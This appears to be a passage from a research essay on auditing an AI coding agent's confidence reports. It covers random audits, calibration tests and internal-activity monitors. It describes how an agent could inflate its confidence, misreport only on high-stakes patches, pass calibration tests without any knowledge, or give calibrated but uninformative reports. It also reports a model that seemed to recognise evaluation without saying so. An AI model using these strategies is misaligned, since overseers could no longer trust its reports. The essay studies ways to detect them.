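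These experiments offer some reassurance that a model can mislead in its answer and still report its doubts, but the belief rating did not affect any outcome in them. If reviewers began to accept patches because of that rating, an agent with a stake in acceptance would have as much reason to inflate it as to inflate any other figure. Training can also change belief ratings directly. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true.

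### Rationales under the same incentives

An agent that would exaggerate a confidence number to get a patch accepted could also write a misleading rationale. Whether the rationale is easier to distort than the number depends on how much of it the reviewer can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk, in which a sender can say anything without a direct penalty, with verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. Most rationales contain some of each. "This fix is robust" is cheap talk, but a reviewer can confirm "the search function drops the new field" by reading the function.

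Disclosure can work well even when the two sides have opposed interests. Suppose every agent has a test log that it can show or withhold but not alter. Agents whose patches pass every test will show their logs. A reviewer who sees no log will then suspect that some tests failed, so agents with only a few failures will show theirs too, to avoid being suspected of more. Eventually only the agents with the worst results have any reason to withhold their logs. But this depends on the reviewer knowing that a log exists. A reviewer who doesn't know that the agent ran an extra test won't notice that its result is missing.

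When claims are checkable, a reviewer can also deter lying by checking only some of them. Suppose the agent gains b from acceptance and loses L for each false claim the reviewer finds, and the reviewer checks a share c of its claims. A false claim that would win acceptance then benefits the agent only if b is greater than cL. If b is 0.04 and L is 1, checking slightly more than 4% of claims is enough to deter such lies, provided the checks are reliable and the agent can't predict which claims the reviewer will choose.

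The reviewer can check the agent's specific reasons before accepting the patch, whereas the user in the Confidence Game gets evidence of a false report only by delegating the task and seeing it fail. Specific reasons therefore have an advantage over confidence figures when the agent has a stake in the decision, even if an honest agent's figures would be more useful.

The advantage does not extend to the rest of the paragraph. An agent that wants acceptance can choose which true facts to mention and how firmly to state its conclusion, and the preference for high-commitment answers suggests that readers would respond to the tone. A number leaves less room for such persuasion. The Confidence Game can't show which kind of report would be distorted more, because its agents send a confidence signal without reasons. A fair test would give one agent the same stake in both cases, have it report a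 probability to some reviewers and reasons to others, and count the faulty patches each group accepted.

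## Auditing stated confidence

The main reply to the worry about exaggeration is that people can score probabilities against outcomes. If an agent gives each of 100 patches a 90% chance of working and only 70 work, anyone with the list and the results can show that the figures were too high, without knowing how the agent produced them. A reviewer can check specific claims in a rationale, but no formula turns the rationale's tone, emphasis and omissions into a score that a company can average over thousands of patches.

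In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) audited Redfin's forecasts this way from outside the company. The property website uses a secret algorithm to label some listings "hot homes", which it defines as having at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in time. If Redfin's claim had been true, the probability of a share that low would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

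### How a random audit works

A software company could audit its coding agent similarly. The agent states its confidence in every patch. The company then picks some patches at random, has someone check them thoroughly regardless of the stated confidence, and compares the results with the agent's figures. It should pick the patches after the agent has reported, so the agent can't know which figures will be scored. It should also include patches that reviewers rejected, since otherwise an agent could avoid being scored by getting its patches rejected, as in *The Confidence Game*.

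The number of checks depends on how large an error the company wants to detect. In the mathematics experiment with gpt-oss-120b, the accuracy of high-confidence answers was 86.8% in the ordinary setting and 74.0% in the game. Suppose a company knows from trials that 86.8% of its agent's high-confidence patches work, and wants to find out whether the share has fallen to 74%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call the power of the test. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

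n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is 0.868 and p₁ is 0.74. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The answer is about 53 cases.

The company should expect about seven failures among the 53 if nothing has changed and about 14 if accuracy has fallen to 74%. A sensible rule is to raise the alarm at 12 or more failures, which gives a false alarm 4% of the time and detects the fall 76% of the time. That detection rate is slightly below the target because failures come in whole numbers.

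Larger errors take far fewer checks to detect. Five were enough to expose the inflated reports in the patch example, where only a third of the patches marked 85% worked. For an agent that claims 90%, the formula gives 69 cases if the true rate is 80%, 253 if it is 85%, and almost 1,500 if it is 88%.

A developer can also use audits to reward accurate reporting in training, without checking every patch. If it scores a random 5% of patches but multiplies each penalty by 20, the agent's expected penalty for a false figure is the same as if the developer had scored them all. This makes the reward noisier, which may slow the agent's learning.

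### One false report in a thousand

Now suppose the agent's high-confidence reports are honest except for one in every 1,000, which is false by design. The chance that n random audits include at least one false report is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 53 audits, the chance is about 5%. To raise it to 95%, the company needs about 3,000.

Even then, the company might audit the false report without recognising it. If the agent reports 95% confidence in its patches and the figure is accurate, about 150 of the 3,000 audited patches will fail, and the false report will look like one more of these failures. One false report in 1,000 would lower the patches' average accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and an audit would need more than 300,000 cases to detect that reliably. Someone would have to investigate each failure and ask whether the agent had reason to expect it. The record of the agent's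 work would be more useful for this than its confidence figures.

Random audits catch generally inflated confidence, but not rare misreports on the cases that matter most. An agent with a stake in having its repairs accepted might report its confidence honestly on routine ones and misreport it only when a great deal depends on the decision. One such error could outweigh everything the agent had saved on the other repairs.

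Uneven sampling helps if the company can tell in advance which patches could do serious harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 high-confidence patches touch the payments system. The company could check all 20, plus a random 49 of the other 980. To estimate overall accuracy, it would count each result from the 49 twenty times, because each of those patches represents 20. These 69 checks would still give little protection against a harm nobody foresaw.

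### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

An audit can also be too easy to pass, because a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can, over time, bring stated and actual frequencies as close together as desired, whatever happens.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method that an agent could apply to patches without reading them. The agent uses only round figures, such as 60% and 70%, and keeps a record for each. Suppose it has marked 50 patches 60%, and 33 of them worked, three more than the figure implies. It has also marked 40 patches 70%, and 22 of them worked, six fewer than implied. For the next patch, the agent picks 60% with probability two thirds and 70% with probability one third.

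If the patch works, marking it 70% improves the record for 70%, while marking it 60% worsens the record for 60%. If the patch fails, the effects are reversed. The agent gives the figure with the smaller error a higher probability of being chosen, setting the probabilities so that the expected gains and losses almost cancel whether or not the patch works. As the number of patches grows, the accumulated errors become small relative to that number, and using a finer set of figures reduces the remaining error further. Foster and Hart suggest the name "backcasting" because the method repairs the record of past forecasts without predicting anything.

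The guarantee depends on randomising, because if the agent's next figure were predictable, an opponent could ruin its calibration by making patches work exactly when the figure was below 50%. Real patches don't behave like that, and an agent with a steady success rate could stay calibrated more simply by always stating that rate, as in the flat reports. The theorem shows that an agent could stay calibrated without any knowledge even if its success rate kept changing.

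Adding more calibration tests, such as a separate test on the patches that follow a failure, doesn't solve the problem if the forecaster knows what the tests are. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) showed that such a forecaster can pass all of them, whatever happens, even if the list of tests is endless.

Tests that reward discrimination as well as calibration are harder to pass. For this reason, Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

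An agent can't get a good Brier score just by choosing confidence figures that balance its past errors. If it chooses them without looking at the patches, every figure will cover the same proportion of correct patches. When 70% of patches are correct, such an agent can't expect a score below 0.21, whereas the sorted reports scored 0.116 (lower is better). To do as well, it would need information that helps it tell correct patches from incorrect ones.

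*Calibeating* also shows that overseers can recalibrate each new forecast using only the results so far. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's miscalibration, even if an opponent chooses both the forecasts and the outcomes. An overseer who learns every outcome can therefore correct for persistently inflated confidence. If the agent's behaviour changes, the overseer may still make serious mistakes until the record reflects the change.

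### Calibrated but not candid

An agent might know a great deal and still choose calibrated reports that reveal little of it. Guo and Shmaya analyse a seller that wants a customer to buy and that faces a penalty, such as damage to its reputation, when its stated probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. The customer sees the seller's message but not the algorithm behind it. If there is no penalty for miscalibration and the customer wouldn't buy without information, no message can lead to a sale. If the penalty is large enough, the seller can do as well as if it had publicly committed to a reporting rule of its choice.

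That rule can serve the customer badly. Suppose an agent knows which 140 of its 200 patches work. The reviewer follows the 80% rule, and as before, each check counts as a loss of 1 unit and each missed fault as a loss of 5. The agent marks all 140 good patches and 35 of the 60 bad ones 80%, and the remaining 25 bad ones 0%. Of the 175 patches marked 80%, 140 work, which is 80%, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. The reviewer accepts those 175 patches, missing 35 faults, and checks the other 25, for a total loss of 175 + 25 = 200. Checking every patch without any report would also have meant a loss of 200, so the reviewer has gained nothing from the agent's knowledge.

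A Brier score doesn't clearly reveal the arrangement. These reports score 0.14, a third better than the 0.21 of an agent that knows nothing. An auditor might be satisfied with that, not realising that the agent would have scored 0 if it had disclosed everything it knew. The score doesn't show how much the agent knew, so there is no obvious pass mark.

It matters, then, whether the agent is penalized for miscalibration on average or for each misleading report. Under a Brier penalty, marking a bad patch 80% instead of 0% adds 0.64 to the agent's penalty every time, so the arrangement benefits the agent only if acceptance is worth a lot to it. A reputation for calibration imposes no such penalty, because the claims are true on average. Guo and Shmaya draw a related contrast with models in which the sender is penalized for each lie about the facts. In those models, a large enough penalty leads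 to full disclosure, because revealing everything is the only way to avoid it.

When the penalty for miscalibration is low, the equilibrium that is best for the seller has the customer buy only some of the time after a favourable message, which reduces what the seller could gain by sending that message too often. A reviewer could create a similar effect by randomly checking some of the patches the agent recommends.

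### Agreement and second opinions

Audits cover only a sample of patches and have to wait for results. Other checks can run on every patch before anyone accepts it, so they have a better chance of catching rare false reports. Suppose one of 1,000 high-confidence reports is false, and a check that catches half of all false reports flags 50 of the patches. A reviewer who reads those 50 has a 50% chance of finding the false report, compared with 5% for 50 patches chosen at random.

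A company could give the agent the same task again in a fresh session and check whether it produces the same result. Two correct patches can look different, so the company might have to compare how they behave on the same inputs. The method of Zollo and colleagues saves computation by repeating questions only while it calibrates the signal. After that, it estimates from a single response how often the model would repeat its answer.

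Agreement is useful for oversight because the overseer measures it, so an agent can't raise it just by writing a higher number. Agreement was a fairly good guide to correctness in the tests by Zollo and colleagues, but a model with a fixed misconception will repeat its mistake, and a strategic model could repeat one on purpose. If an incentive leads a model to submit a faulty patch as sound, a second copy with the same incentive may well do the same.

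A second model could estimate the chance that each patch works, and the reviewer could look first at the patches where this estimate is far below the agent's. This would have worked for the Open Library patch, where the agent told to look for bugs was far less confident than the ordinary reviewer. The second model needs the task, the code and preferably the ability to run tests, but it doesn't need access to the agent's internals. It should have no stake in whether the patch is accepted, and it may judge more independently if it doesn't see the agent's reasons.

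The evidence for second opinions is mixed. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three companies' models to predict, before a repair, whether it would succeed, the models usually agreed and were usually wrong together. A judge that sees only text also has limited information. Mason and Anand tried to detect fabricated answers from features of the text. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.63, and combinations of several features never exceeded 0.70. They point out that training can change all such features, so a model can learn to hedge or cite convincingly without becoming more accurate. A second model that runs the code doesn't have this limitation because it gathers its own evidence.

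### Readings of internal activity

A model's internal activity may be harder to fake than its words. One simple measure of that activity is token entropy, which is how spread out the model's token probabilities are. Mason and Anand argue that ordinary training can easily change what a model writes about its confidence but can't change entropy separately from what the model computes. In their tests, entropy separated good responses from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.757. When they could verify only 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, selecting those answers by entropy improved detection by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points over the methods that used only text.

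That is a modest gain, and the signal reversed for one important kind of error, because the models were more certain when inventing citations than when giving real ones. The argument also depends on ordinary training, since the link between entropy and accuracy might weaken if a developer began to reward models for low entropy. Overseers can use the signal only if the provider releases token probabilities.

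A trained probe, like the one Miao and Ungar built for small open models, can extract more information. But its readings, like stated confidence, may be wrong on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

Researchers have also begun to translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about what was going on inside the model.

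The researchers used this method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated but did not say so. A model that recognises a test could report its confidence honestly during the test and exaggerate it elsewhere. Auditing real work, and choosing the cases only after the model has reported, reduces that risk.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a sentence could help rebuild the activations and still mislead a human reader. The descriptions also don't give probabilities, so an overseer would need data on outcomes to learn how often a worrying description accompanies a wrong answer.

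Anthropic already relies on such readings to some extent. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reports that some of the company's production monitors are based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. The team considers the work more urgent because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) also notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

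Auditing is also difficult because only the developer can read the activations of most commercial models, and the developer usually profits when customers accept the model's work. A customer who worries that an agent exaggerates its confidence would have to trust the developer to report the monitor's results, or persuade it to give an independent auditor access.

### Tasks whose outcome nobody can verify

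All these checks depend at some point on knowing which outputs were right, and sometimes nobody can find out. Suppose an agent recommends one of two designs for a system that should last ten years, and is 80% confident that it will be cheaper to maintain. The company builds only that one, so it never learns what the other would have cost to maintain. Nobody can compute a Brier score for the 80%, and collecting many such recommendations doesn't help, because none of them has a known outcome.

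The agent's reasons can't be scored either. A reviewer can confirm some of the facts in them, for instance that volunteers no longer maintain software the rejected design needs. But since nobody knows which recommendations were good, nobody can learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany good ones. Reviewers would also lack the feedback that seemed to help people use explanations in the studies Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

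Mason and Anand showed that a supervisor has to reward true and invented answers equally on such tasks. They add that supervisors in practice tend to prefer a plausible answer to an admission of ignorance, so the rewards may favour invention.

Many tasks that seem unverifiable can be verified with enough work. Mason and Anand limit their argument to supervision during use, and note that people who prepare training data can spend much longer on each example. A company could also take longer over each case in an occasional audit. If establishing the truth takes 40 hours per case, an audit of 53 cases takes 2,120 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. That may be worthwhile for an agent that makes thousands of important recommendations.

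When no amount of work would settle the question, an overseer can only judge an agent's stated confidence by its record on similar tasks with known outcomes. If an agent's one-year cost estimates have proved accurate, its ten-year estimates might deserve some trust. But calibration often deteriorates on unfamiliar tasks, and here the overseer would never get a result that revealed this.
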